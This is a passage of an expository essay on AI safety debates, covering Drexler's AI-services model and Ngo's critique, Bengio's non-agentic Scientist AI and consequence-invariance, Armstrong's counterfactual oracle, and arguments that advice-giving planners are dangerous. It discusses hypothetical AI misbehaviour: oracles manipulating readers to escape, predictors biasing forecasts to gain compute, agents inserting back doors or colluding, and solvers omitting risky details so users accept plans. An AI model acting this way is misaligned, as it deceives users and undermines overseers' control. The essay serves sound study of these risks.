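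The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team, and in 1968 he showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It is hard to think of a group with a better head start, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

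Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart could have travelled forward in time to see a modern computer, because most tools need thousands of small insights before they are effective, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. In a 1999 essay, he had complained more generally that futurists underestimate how much each field depends on progress in others. One of his examples was Drexler's nanotechnology, with its almost self-sufficient factories. A small group can pull far ahead of the rest of the world only if its own research is enough to advance its technology, and if that technology is enough to dominate everything else. Twenty years later, Drexler's model of AI relied on many loosely connected contributors, which is much closer to Hanson's picture of progress.

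Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure differently. He argued that a group's improvements compound only through the work it does itself. Engelbart's team could improve its own software, but it couldn't improve the chips it bought or make its electricity cheaper. Yudkowsky didn't think the team would have achieved a runaway even if it had made its own chips. But he expected improvements to compound faster as a project took over more of its supply chain and research, and he thought AI would go much further in this direction than computer tools had.

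Hanson's doubts do not refute Drexler, because they concern a single firm outrunning everyone else, and Drexler's model works whether many companies share the gains or one project pulls ahead. Hanson thought tools improving tools across a whole economy was a normal source of growth. A bigger problem for Drexler is that such bursts of improvement usually run out, and he gives no reason to think this one would last. A present-day AI company falls between Engelbart's team and UberTool. Its models write much of its code, but it still depends on other firms for most of its hardware.

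### Can separate services keep up?

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo responded to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several months of conversations with him. Ngo found it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that services would remain the best way to build powerful AI, because it is hard to make sure that each service is safe if they are very capable, and hard to combine weaker ones into something that can compete with one integrated agent.

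Ngo used his own post as an example of a task that doesn't divide well. While writing it, he had to maintain and revise an overall impression of Drexler's ideas and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and pass the result to another that did the writing. A system might well learn some division of labour by itself. But Drexler's proposal requires each part to have a known task, and Ngo thought that parts designed for human comprehension would perform worse than whatever structure training produced. End-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result, was already outperforming systems assembled from hand-designed parts. He added that if "service" meant any part that does useful computing, each lobe of the human brain would count as one.

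Drexler's answer in his report is that developers would still train many skills separately and combine them, because end-to-end training works towards a particular end, while general ability involves many tasks with different ends. He adds that whatever allows different skills to work together inside one agent should also be able to connect separate services. This shows that services could match an integrated system in principle, but not that they would be as cheap to build, which was the question Ngo had raised.

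Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for very different tasks. If AI services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine the services in one system, especially one that could pick up new tasks without retraining. He has been largely right. The same language model can now translate, summarise and write code, and companies adapt general models to particular jobs instead of building every specialised model from scratch.

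Drexler's central claim still holds, because one general model can do the separate research tasks in turn, but his case for oversight is weaker. He had suggested that people could monitor a system by watching which services it called on. A program that organises food production would have ordinary reasons to consult a service on food delivery, but a request to one specialising in nerve poison synthesis would raise an alarm. If both requests go to the same general model, monitors can't tell them apart by destination and have to examine what the program asked.

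Someone or something also has to combine the services for each new task. Ngo thought that an "overseer" service trained to do this would need to understand the world broadly and plan over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into limited services too, but that depends on the disputed question of whether such tasks can be divided. The closest thing to a worked example in Drexler's report is an engineering design system in which one part discusses the client's wishes, another turns them into a specification, and a third generates and scores designs. This approach is convincing for designing a bridge, but it is less clear how anyone would divide up the work of running a company for ten years.

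Ngo's last major worry was that people would remove themselves from decision-making. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on the way another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It might then combine its narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Gwern Branwen had made a broader economic case that tools would give way to agents. Drexler accepted in his report that machines will make many tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields, because those decisions must be fast. For strategy, he thought quality mattered more than speed, and a system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer leaders excellent options. He expected senior people to keep their authority. According to Ngo, though, Drexler agreed that such a consolidated system would be dangerous,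 and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

Ngo thought that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, but he didn't expect the services to stay ahead of such an agent. He thought someone would eventually be able to build one, and that it would be more efficient and work harder at improving itself. He did not trust the world's governments and companies to coordinate well enough to stop it.

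## Bengio's case for a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Ngo doubted that separate services could keep up with a single integrated agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a single integrated system that isn't an agent, called Scientist AI. It would cover as many subjects as a general agent but would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then gave a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to make such a system dangerous.

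Karnofsky expected a tool to have no aim of its own because nobody would program one into it. But developers now train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and Bengio worries that training can produce goals nobody chose.

### Where unwanted goals might come from

Developers first train a language model to continue what people have written, including their ambitions, flattery and lies. They then reward it for answers that human evaluators like. Bengio and colleagues think either stage can lead to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to see in the system's answers.

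In the 2025 proposal, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (the means to affect the world) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal). Each is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control. They keep the intelligence, reduce the affordances to reporting a probability, and try to eliminate the goals. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared the result to the laws of physics, since a very good simulation of them would predict what people do without any preference about it.

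### From "X" to "someone claimed X"

If a newspaper reports that a bank is sound, a language model trained on the article learns to produce similar sentences. For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues would instead record that this newspaper, on this date, stated that the bank is sound, which is true even if the bank is about to fail. They call this step contextualization. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements enter the data without being attributed to a speaker.

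That leaves few plain facts outside mathematics and science, and the system still has to learn what is true. So whenever it explains why someone made a claim, it has to consider the truth of the claim as one possible cause. The newspaper may have called the bank sound because it is sound, because the bank's press office said so, or because the owner holds shares in it. The system treats "the bank is sound" as an unobserved variable with its own probability, which must also fit the bank's accounts and what other people wrote. A user who asks whether the bank is sound could then get a different answer from the one a newspaper would give.

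The central part is the predictor, a neural network that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. It is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which nobody could calculate in full. The full calculation would list every possible explanation of the world and give simpler ones more starting weight, halving the weight for each extra bit in the explanation. It would then reweight them all by how well they account for a fixed set of data. The posterior probability of a statement is the average of the explanations' predictions, using those weights. A second network, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might help, such as "the bank has lost money on property loans", and the predictor estimates their probabilities too.

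By Bengio and colleagues' definition, such a predictor is honest even when it is wrong, because its answers depend on the starting weights, the data and the available computing power, and never on the effects those answers would have.

A scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail to screen each answer before release. The predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, and the scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise that probability too much. The scaffold does take consequences into account, but people can inspect its code, and they choose the harm and the threshold.

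### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose the system publishes the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank this month. If it publishes 10%, they stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 99%, they panic and the chance is 99%. Either forecast would be correct once published.

Suppose the developers wait to see what happens and then penalise the system by the square of its error. The average penalty is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast, because a near-certain outcome is easier to predict. Training on the results would therefore push the system towards the forecast that ruins the bank, although nobody wanted a bank run. In his talk, Bengio described a more alarming case in which a system trained to reduce its future errors biases its predictions so that engineers give it more computing power.

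Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent this. It requires that training never reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or would happen, when someone releases its answers. It even bars developers from choosing between saved versions of the network based on how well each version's forecasts turned out in use.

The predictor may still learn what its forecasts would do. If someone asks how likely a run is if the system publishes 99%, it should answer 99%. Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an intervention, a change that someone makes to the world, and write the condition for a consistent forecast *q* as:

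*q* = Q(run | context, do(publish *q*))

Here Q is the predictor's estimate. The equation requires the published number to equal that estimate once the predictor accounts for the effect of publishing the number. Both 10% and 99% satisfy it, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to publish. The scaffold chooses by an explicit rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. The choice still affects the bank, but people wrote the rule and can check it.

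The paper also gives a mathematical version of consequence-invariance. For every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version in the same way. In the paper's example, a point moves left or right along a line, and a published forecast shifts the odds of each move. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry can't guide the point from any position to a chosen spot on the right, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards the matching spot on the left. It could still hold the point at the centre, which is its own mirror image. The condition therefore protects only against steering towards outcomes that have an equally likely counterpart, and the authors have not yet worked out exactly how it relates to the plain-language requirement.

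The requirement applies only within a training run, so the design does not remove all outcome feedback. Developers may later record what happened when they released the system's answers and add those records to the data for the next run. The next predictor would then learn from a world that its predecessor had influenced, though neither would have been rewarded for that influence. If developers also kept whichever training recipe had produced the most successful forecasts in use, their choice could bring back some of the pressure to influence outcomes.

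### Armstrong's counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, had already looked for a way to stop an oracle from gaining anything from the effects of its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), he and O'Rourke assumed a worst case in which the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent, escaping would earn it the highest reward, and at least one possible answer would get its readers to release it.

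In their design, a random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its reward. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best policy is to predict what will happen if nobody does. In the bank example, it would answer 10%. Manipulating readers wouldn't increase its reward, provided it can't manipulate the automatic scoring. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which no path leads from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward.

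Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network forecast 6, the company made 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct once published. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts stayed hidden, but not when they were public. The oracle thus avoids self-fulfilling predictions, but its forecasts are wrong when people read them.

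That can be an advantage because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves, since a good warning leads someone to prevent the harm. But the design works only for questions whose answers a machine can check later. It also requires that people not put a hidden question to a second oracle, or the first may predict a world in which they read the second one's reply.

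Bengio and colleagues borrow the idea for some questions, asking the predictor to suppose that its answer has no effect on the world. The larger difference is that Armstrong and O'Rourke start with an oracle that already wants to escape and remove its reason to manipulate people, whereas Bengio hopes to train a system that never acquires such preferences.

### What the theorem shows

Training never reaches the ideal posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also have to show that an imperfect predictor is unlikely to be dangerous. In the 2026 paper, a predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail running, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering at all. The theorem bounds the chance of ending up with one:

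chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

If all the predictors that training might start from are grouped by how far they are from the ideal posterior, R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share within any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million at every step of training.

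The proof takes only a few lines because it relies almost entirely on the assumptions that R is tiny and C is not very large. The argument for a tiny R is that the harms in question require many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, which could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly passed 100 critical replies to each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. Bengio made a similar calculation for the board game Go. If about one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs a hundred such moves to win, random play wins with a probability of 10 to the power of minus 200.

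These numbers are far less reassuring than they look, because a network uses the same weights for all its answers. A single wrong idea, such as that flattering a vulnerable user does no harm, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. The paper says that its theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figures are only illustrative. But without independence, it has no comparable calculation of how small R is for a real network. The Go example also shows that rarity isn't enough. Winning strategies are extremely rare among random ones, yet training finds them easily when it rewards winning.

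A lot therefore depends on C, which is where consequence-invariance matters. If training never rewards answers for their effects, it does not directly select for predictors that cause harm. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that makes a network easier to train. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar errors, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

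The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimate of the harm. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor that causes it may not count as dangerous. The authors must also assume that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. But the guardrail checks answers one at a time, and a thousand answers about training methods might each look harmless but together allow someone to build a dangerous system.

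The theorem is about whether the predictor will turn against its users. It does not cover three other large risks: people misusing an honest predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

### Building smarter AI is an intended use

The 2025 proposal lists three main uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists make discoveries, acting as a guardrail on AI agents, and helping people "more safely build even smarter (superintelligent) AIs". Bengio therefore wants his design to be a trustworthy assistant for using AI to improve AI, not a way to stop that work.

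Bengio and colleagues would ask Scientist AI whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. They fear that an untrustworthy agent helping to design its successor could sabotage the work by proposing code with hidden back doors that served its own goals. They think a safe superintelligent agent might be necessary to defend people against a rogue one. Karnofsky similarly hoped that a tool would help with Friendliness theory before anyone built an agent.

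Scientist AI would keep no memory from one question to the next, which rules out lasting self-modification while it is in use. It would not adjust to the result of an answer unless someone fed the result back, and training would not reward it for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues deliberately keep feedback from research. In their research cycle, the system proposes competing theories and picks the experiments most likely to decide between them. People run or simulate these experiments and add the results to the data. In AI research, an experiment may be just a training run on a small model, which a scaffold could start without human help.

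Honesty might even strengthen the feedback. A laboratory would waste less computing power on unpromising training methods if it could ask which of a hundred was most likely to work and get a well-calibrated answer. In Burtsev's terms, more of the AI's potential contributions would pass testing and reach the next system. That system might be safer than one designed by a scheming agent, but there is no reason to expect it to take longer to develop.

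The 2025 paper treats recursive self-improvement as a danger and defines it as the point where AI innovation no longer requires people. By that definition, a predictor that only answers people's questions is far from recursive self-improvement. But the paper also predicts that any laboratory able to run many copies of an AI as good as its best researchers would get a large boost. The copies wouldn't need goals to provide that boost, and it could be considerable well before people became unnecessary.

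Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about narrow agents. They suggest that a general Scientist AI could generate training data for specialised systems with no knowledge of persuasion or hacking, and they think such a system could not escape human control by itself. But if a specialised system were an agent with a drive to preserve itself, it might collude with others with complementary skills, or find "a way to create more capable versions of itself". They conclude that the safest AI is strictly non-agentic. They mention self-improvement here in only half a sentence and describe no mechanism, but an agent that specialised in AI research would already have the relevant skills.

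### Objections and replies

LawZero's own papers include many of the published objections, with replies. One objection is that an AI that can't act, by running experiments, searching for information and adapting to what it finds, will lose to one that can. Data gathered only by observation also often leave it unclear which of two things caused the other. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scaffold or a person can take these actions while the predictor stays unchanged. For instance, a scaffold could search a database and pass the results to the predictor as context. The argument about the predictor still applies, but the combined system may be an agent, and the theorem doesn't cover the safety of such combinations.

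Another objection is that a system may know things it doesn't report, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (the "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk). Bengio answers that with enough data and computing power, the predictor's confident answers would be reliable, and the worst it could do is say "unknown" when it knows the answer. He considers this sufficient for safety because a guardrail can block whatever it is unsure about. The 2026 paper adds that the predictor must express its reasoning in ordinary language, which people can audit, but concedes that some of what the network represents internally might never be put into words. For a network with limited training, Bengio's answer therefore depends again on the argument that coordinated deception is rare.

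When an audience member asked which part of the plan was most likely to prove hard, Bengio said the meaning of the unobserved statements. Inside the system, "the bank is sound" might gradually come to mean something else, such as "respectable people say the bank is sound". He had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested testing whether the system uses such statements as an ordinary language model would. Another questioner worried that attackers could plant falsehoods in the training data. Bengio replied that the system would store doubtful material as claims by a named source. This protects against a false web page but, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, not against an attack on the software that separates facts from claims.

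Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also turn the predictor into an agent with a loop like Tallinn's "master" program. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail against this, along with security measures, laws and treaties, and say that technical solutions alone won't be enough. Someone with a copy of the predictor could remove the guardrail, so this defence depends on who controls the system and on their incentives.

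### What exists so far

The 2026 paper describes a design and an argument, and doesn't report a trained Scientist AI. It sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished method for achieving it. The 2025 proposal notes that researchers had tried the relevant training techniques only on small, specialised problems, with networks much smaller than those of the leading companies, and had yet to show whether the techniques would scale.

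LawZero's list of its research includes the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and one set of experiments, which used existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, the result may mean that a model could recognise when it is being trained. This is relevant to the dangers of ordinary models, but the experiments didn't test whether the proposed alternative would avoid those dangers.

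LawZero's less ambitious short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail. The full predictor would have to be trained from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may already have absorbed their goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the safety argument, says the organisation is now also working on agentic extensions of the predictor.

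## The case that a powerful planner is dangerous even if it only gives advice

Bengio's design is meant to ensure that a predictor has no reason to steer anyone. Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI applies even if that works. If a system is very good at finding ways to reach a goal, some of the ways it finds may do enormous damage, and it then makes little difference whether the system or its user carries them out. People who argue along these lines often run together three claims that need different evidence:

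- **The plan is harmful.** It achieves what the user asked for, but it also does something the user would have refused, and the user doesn't notice in time.
- **The explanation misleads.** The user gets a wrong picture of the plan because the solver selected its wording for the effect it would have.
- **The system has goals.** The solver has aims of its own and gives the answers that serve them.

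A harmful plan requires neither deceit nor goals, so a user could get one from a perfectly honest system.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky argued that a tool AI was much less simple than it sounded, and that designing a safe one would take almost the same expertise as designing a safe agent. He did not claim that a tool was impossible, and he allowed that it might be the best design. Karnofsky had said that only the function that predicts outcomes had to do anything new, but Yudkowsky counted four parts that nobody knew how to build. The "Google Maps AGI" would have to work out what the user wants, model the world, pick a plan without looking at every possible one, and explain its choice.

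Route planners such as Google Maps can't check every possible route, so they use methods such as A* search, which extends the most promising partial routes first, judging them by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Faster versions guarantee only that the route is at most a known multiple of the shortest length. The route the user sees therefore depends on the shortcuts in the search as well as on the scoring rule. The shortcuts matter far more in general-purpose planning, because there is no reliable way to tell how far a half-finished plan is from success. Even a careful check of the scoring rule would not show what sort of plan the search tends to find.

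Karnofsky had imagined running the human method of prediction on better hardware. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue that this would not be enough. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns does to a cube, yet it took about thirty years of mathematics, programming and computing time to show that any starting position can be solved in 20 turns or fewer. Nobody finds such short solutions by planning the way people naturally do. Researchers had to understand the puzzle's structure and write programs that work differently from human planning. A solver that could beat humanity's best efforts at such problems would need to do original computer science and write its own code.

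People did all this without rewriting their own brains, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, so the argument doesn't show that a strong solver must modify itself. But it does undermine the idea that the solver is a fixed program whose steps people have read. A solver that invents and runs new algorithms while it works on a question is running code that nobody has inspected. It has also become a better solver until it finishes that question, even if its weights stay the same.

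Explaining the result is difficult too. When a chess program such as Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer to "why?" is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A solver might offer a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could tell from reading it whether the protein would work. After taking a dozen such answers on trust, a user might ask for plans that people can understand. But then the solver has to select an explanation as well, and Yudkowsky saw trouble with both of the obvious standards:

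- If the standard is how accurately the user understands the plan, an accurate explanation can still do harm. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the solver replies that death is certain and near. The patient gives up and commits suicide. The forecast was correct, the disease is gone, and the cure cost nothing.
- If the standard is how well things turn out, the solver may tell the user something false because believing it leads to a better result.

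The patient's case goes wrong mainly because the search counts the patient's reaction to the answer as part of the plan, and less because the answer is inaccurate. Google Maps avoids this because a fixed routine draws whichever route the search picked. That works for plans short enough to show in full, but when a plan has billions of steps, something must decide what to leave out, and the same dilemma returns.

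Karnofsky answered in the comments that software developers often make complicated programs understandable. He guessed that the winners of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, had good ways to display why their program made its recommendations, but said this was an intuition he might look into. Yudkowsky had cited the same program as one that is hard to understand, because it blended 107 algorithms. He also argued that telling a system to only make suggestions was "just more English" until someone turned it into mathematics that behaved as intended.

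### What a strong search can turn up

Bostrom saw two ways a tool could go wrong. Its search may find a solution that meets the formal criterion in a way nobody intended. The search may also become sophisticated enough to plan its own work, for instance by looking for ways to get more computing power, and so behave like an agent before it returns any answer. *Superintelligence* gives a real example of the first problem. Researchers used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation, and the winning circuit turned out to be a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The program had no goals beyond its scoring rule, so the example is not evidence that a search would become an agent.

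In the reading-group discussion *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, one participant took Bostrom to mean that a strong enough search is more or less a goal. Another objected that anyone can pause a conventional constraint solver (a program that looks for values meeting a list of conditions) and predict exactly what it will do next, so no agent could emerge inside it unseen. That participant made an exception for opaque searches, such as those that use neural networks, and the exception now covers nearly all the systems people worry about.

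The LessWrong post *Tools versus agents* gives a reason to expect that a harmful plan would also look harmless. Suppose a plan begins with a list of people to kill. Even if the tool disguised it well, users would grow suspicious after the first deaths and stop, so the plan would fail. A search for plans that work will therefore reject it and favour plans that nobody wants to stop, at least until it is too late. The tool need not be malicious for this to happen, but the search must predict whether people will keep following the plan.

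A plan can also be dangerous without any selection for secrecy. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, imagines someone asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works, and the owner publishes it without thinking to ask whether the generator would make a good bomb. The model would have said yes. Once the design is public, anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home, and nobody can withdraw the information. Wentworth argues that powerful AI is valuable because it can handle problems too complicated for people, and that on those problems people don't know which questions they need to ask.

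Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that nothing is inherently safe, and that advocates of tools usually claim only that a tool would not optimise against its user. Wentworth compared such a tool to an aeroplane with identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, placed side by side. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one, and the remedy was to change the lever. He argued that a system's designers have to handle a danger correctly only once, but if they leave it to the users, someone has to get it right every time. Shah found this clearer but too strong, since accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology. He thought people could keep doing part of the checking until well after advanced AI arrives.

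Of the replies to the argument about planners, Shah's most directly answers the claim that plans are harmful. It works best for dangers that cause small accidents first, but a design for a garage bomb gives people little chance to learn from experience. Another commenter said the scenario was about the spread of dangerous technology and had nothing to do with misaligned AI. That is a fair objection, because a human inventor could make the same mistake. A solver would mainly make that mistake more common by producing far more designs that no one fully understands. Wentworth agreed that developers would have to restrict access to such a model, but a small group of well-meaning users could also forget to ask about bombs.

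### The agent that a question-answerer writes

Veedrac, a pseudonymous LessWrong author, applied the argument to self-improvement in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. The post tells a story about a language model that has no wants, keeps no memory from one question to the next, and can do perhaps ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

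The user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac describes what might have happened if the user had. Many attempts would crash or order too many paperclips. But in one call, the model might detect that the parts were badly coordinated and add a timer. In another it might add a shared database, and in a third it might shut down duplicated work, until the programs had become a self-improving system built around a model that never changed. The tiger in the title is the model's ability to find very good answers, and agents are only the means by which those answers do damage.

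Engineers now routinely write such loops, so the model's suggestion is no longer far-fetched. Runaway self-improvement is much less certain. Veedrac assumes that useful changes accumulate faster than errors, but Burtsev's ratio leaves open whether they do. Veedrac also grants that it was easy not to run the program, and would have been harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get the user to run it. So even on this account, a system without goals is safer in at least one respect.

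One commenter pointed out that many highly optimised answers are harmless, such as the length of a piece of wood to atomic precision, which is only a number. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because the question allows so few kinds of answer. On that view, the danger depends on how open the request is as well as how capable the solver is, and "find the cheapest way to do this" is almost completely open.

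### A request for a cheaper training run

Suppose a company has a language model that scores 70% on a programming test, and an engineer asks a solver for the cheapest way to train one that scores 75%. With invented figures, the solver might compare these plans:

| Plan | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train a larger model by the usual method | $900,000 | 6 weeks |
| The engineer asks the solver for improvements to the method, tests each on a small model and reports back, 60 times | $250,000 | 12 weeks |
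| A script does the asking and testing 4,000 times without supervision, then trains the full model with the best method | $110,000 | 9 days |

The solver recommends the script because it uses less of the engineer's time, which costs money. The solver needs no preference for autonomy to do this. Once the engineer starts the script, the solver and the script together are an agent by Chen and colleagues' definition, even though the solver itself still only answers questions.

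Whether the plan is harmful depends on what happens during those nine days. With 4,000 attempts, the script is likely to find methods that raise the score without making the model better at programming, such as training on text that resembles the test questions. The script also runs code that the solver wrote and nobody has read, and one method might cost less because it takes over another team's machines. If the company then uses the new model as its solver, the research feedback loop is complete, with one human decision at the start and another at the end.

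The explanation could be honest throughout. "An automated search over training methods, with 4,000 trials" is a true description of the plan. But if the developers had trained the solver to produce plans that users accept, it might have learned not to mention the unread code in its explanations, because engineers hesitate when they see it mentioned.

The example doesn't show that the solver has goals. We would have reason to suspect that it does if it recommended unattended loops even when they cost more, or worked them into its answers to unrelated questions.

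Karnofsky expected a user who disliked an answer to add a constraint and ask again, but each constraint excludes only what the user thought to name. If the engineer requires a person to approve every trial, the next-cheapest plan may be to hire someone to click "approve" 4,000 times. In Veedrac's story, when the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different model.

A participant in the Bostrom reading group suggested a more general precaution. Users would ask only what some person or group could do to achieve a result, and the planner would assume that they followed the plan exactly. The participant added that a tool AI must never carry out the plan. Here, the company would have to forbid plans that use the solver. That would rule out the script, but also the plan in which the engineer consults the solver 60 times, so the company would lose much of what makes a solver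 useful for AI research.

### Drexler's answers

Drexler proposes scoring advice by what would happen if the client followed it, in order to discourage misleading explanations. Suppose a piece of advice is worth *V* if the client follows it and nothing otherwise, and the client follows it with probability *p*. A solver scored on actual results earns *p* × *V* on average, so it can gain by raising *p*, through persuasion or by leaving things out. Under Drexler's proposal, the solver earns *V* regardless of *p*, so it gains nothing by making the client more likely to follow the advice.

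In the example, the script saves $140,000 compared with the engineer's 60 rounds. Suppose 30% of engineers would accept the plan after a frank description that mentions the unread code, and 90% would accept it after a bland one. If the system is scored on actual results, the frank description earns an average of $42,000 and the bland one $126,000. Under Drexler's rule, both earn $140,000. The rule removes the reward for misleading the engineer but doesn't favour the frank description, so developers would still have to reward accuracy separately.

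The same rule weakens the argument in *Tools versus agents*, as long as the score assumes that people carry out the whole plan. Disclosing a plan's later steps then doesn't lower its score, even if people would abandon it halfway, so the search doesn't favor plans that hide those steps.

But Drexler's rule does not make the plan safer, and the script still ranks first. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding harmful options depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. He would have the solver present several options with their costs, benefits and risks, instead of only the top one. The engineer could then decide that supervision was worth an extra $140,000, provided that the list of risks mentioned the unread code.

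Splitting design into bounded tasks, as in Drexler's engineering system, mainly addresses the claim about goals. No part of that system is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler expects training to remove any activity outside a part's task, because it wastes computing power. This is reasonable if the activity is wasteful. But if gathering resources or managing the search helps a part score well, training would strengthen that behavior, which was Bostrom's worry.

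The division does less to prevent harmful designs, since the part that generates designs is still a powerful search and could produce Wentworth's generator from a specification that never mentions bombs. To catch such designs, Drexler relies on further services that predict what people would object to and report how a design might fail or have perverse effects. One of them might well check for the problem that the owner forgot to ask about. This would move the responsibility from the user to the designers, as Wentworth wanted. These services would not necessarily stop the training script, because Drexler would let basic AI research run without waiting for people.

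### Does good planning require goals?

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this on Discord in 2021. Ngo distinguished a system that works out the best plan for a given situation from one that chooses its words to achieve something. Both reason about consequences, but only the second uses that reasoning to pursue an aim of its own.

Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was possible in principle and would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. It would be about one line of code away from an agent, since someone could give it the real situation and connect its output to something that acts. He also doubted that training would reliably produce the safer kind. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* accepted the one-line argument in the limiting case but thought it confusing for realistic systems, because anyone carrying out a plan has to keep thinking while doing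 so.

Much of what Yudkowsky said in the discussion applies whether or not the system has goals. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a superintelligence that sends DNA sequences for tiny self-assembling machines straight to a laboratory and one whose users retype the sequences into an email. He asked Ngo to imagine a mindless time machine that outputs whatever will lead to the most paperclips. It would be as deadly as any agent trying to maximize paperclips, because the danger lies in the actions that produce the most paperclips. This argument about harmful plans is convincing when users can't evaluate the plan, but the retyping step matters more when a competent reader would reject it.

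Ngo's doubts were mostly about goals. He argued that people seek power partly because evolution shaped them to survive and compete, and that training a system to answer questions would give it little reason to develop the same drives. GPT-3, then a leading language model, could do a fair amount of reasoning without behaving much like an agent. Ngo therefore expected systems to become better than people at understanding the world, and at research, before they became dangerous agents. He asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on influencing the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system clever enough to design such machines, and that the system would not sort its thinking into those two categories.

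Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had memorised many shallow patterns, and that harder problems would require deeper ones that carry over from task to task, just as any system trained to drive red cars well would also be nearly able to drive blue ones. He made an exception for mathematics, where a machine that only wrote proofs for a computer to check might become superhuman without being an agent. He thought science was harder to make safe because people have to judge the answers, and the system has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. He also conceded that AI had become much more capable without self-improvement, which he had not expected when he debated Hanson in 2008.

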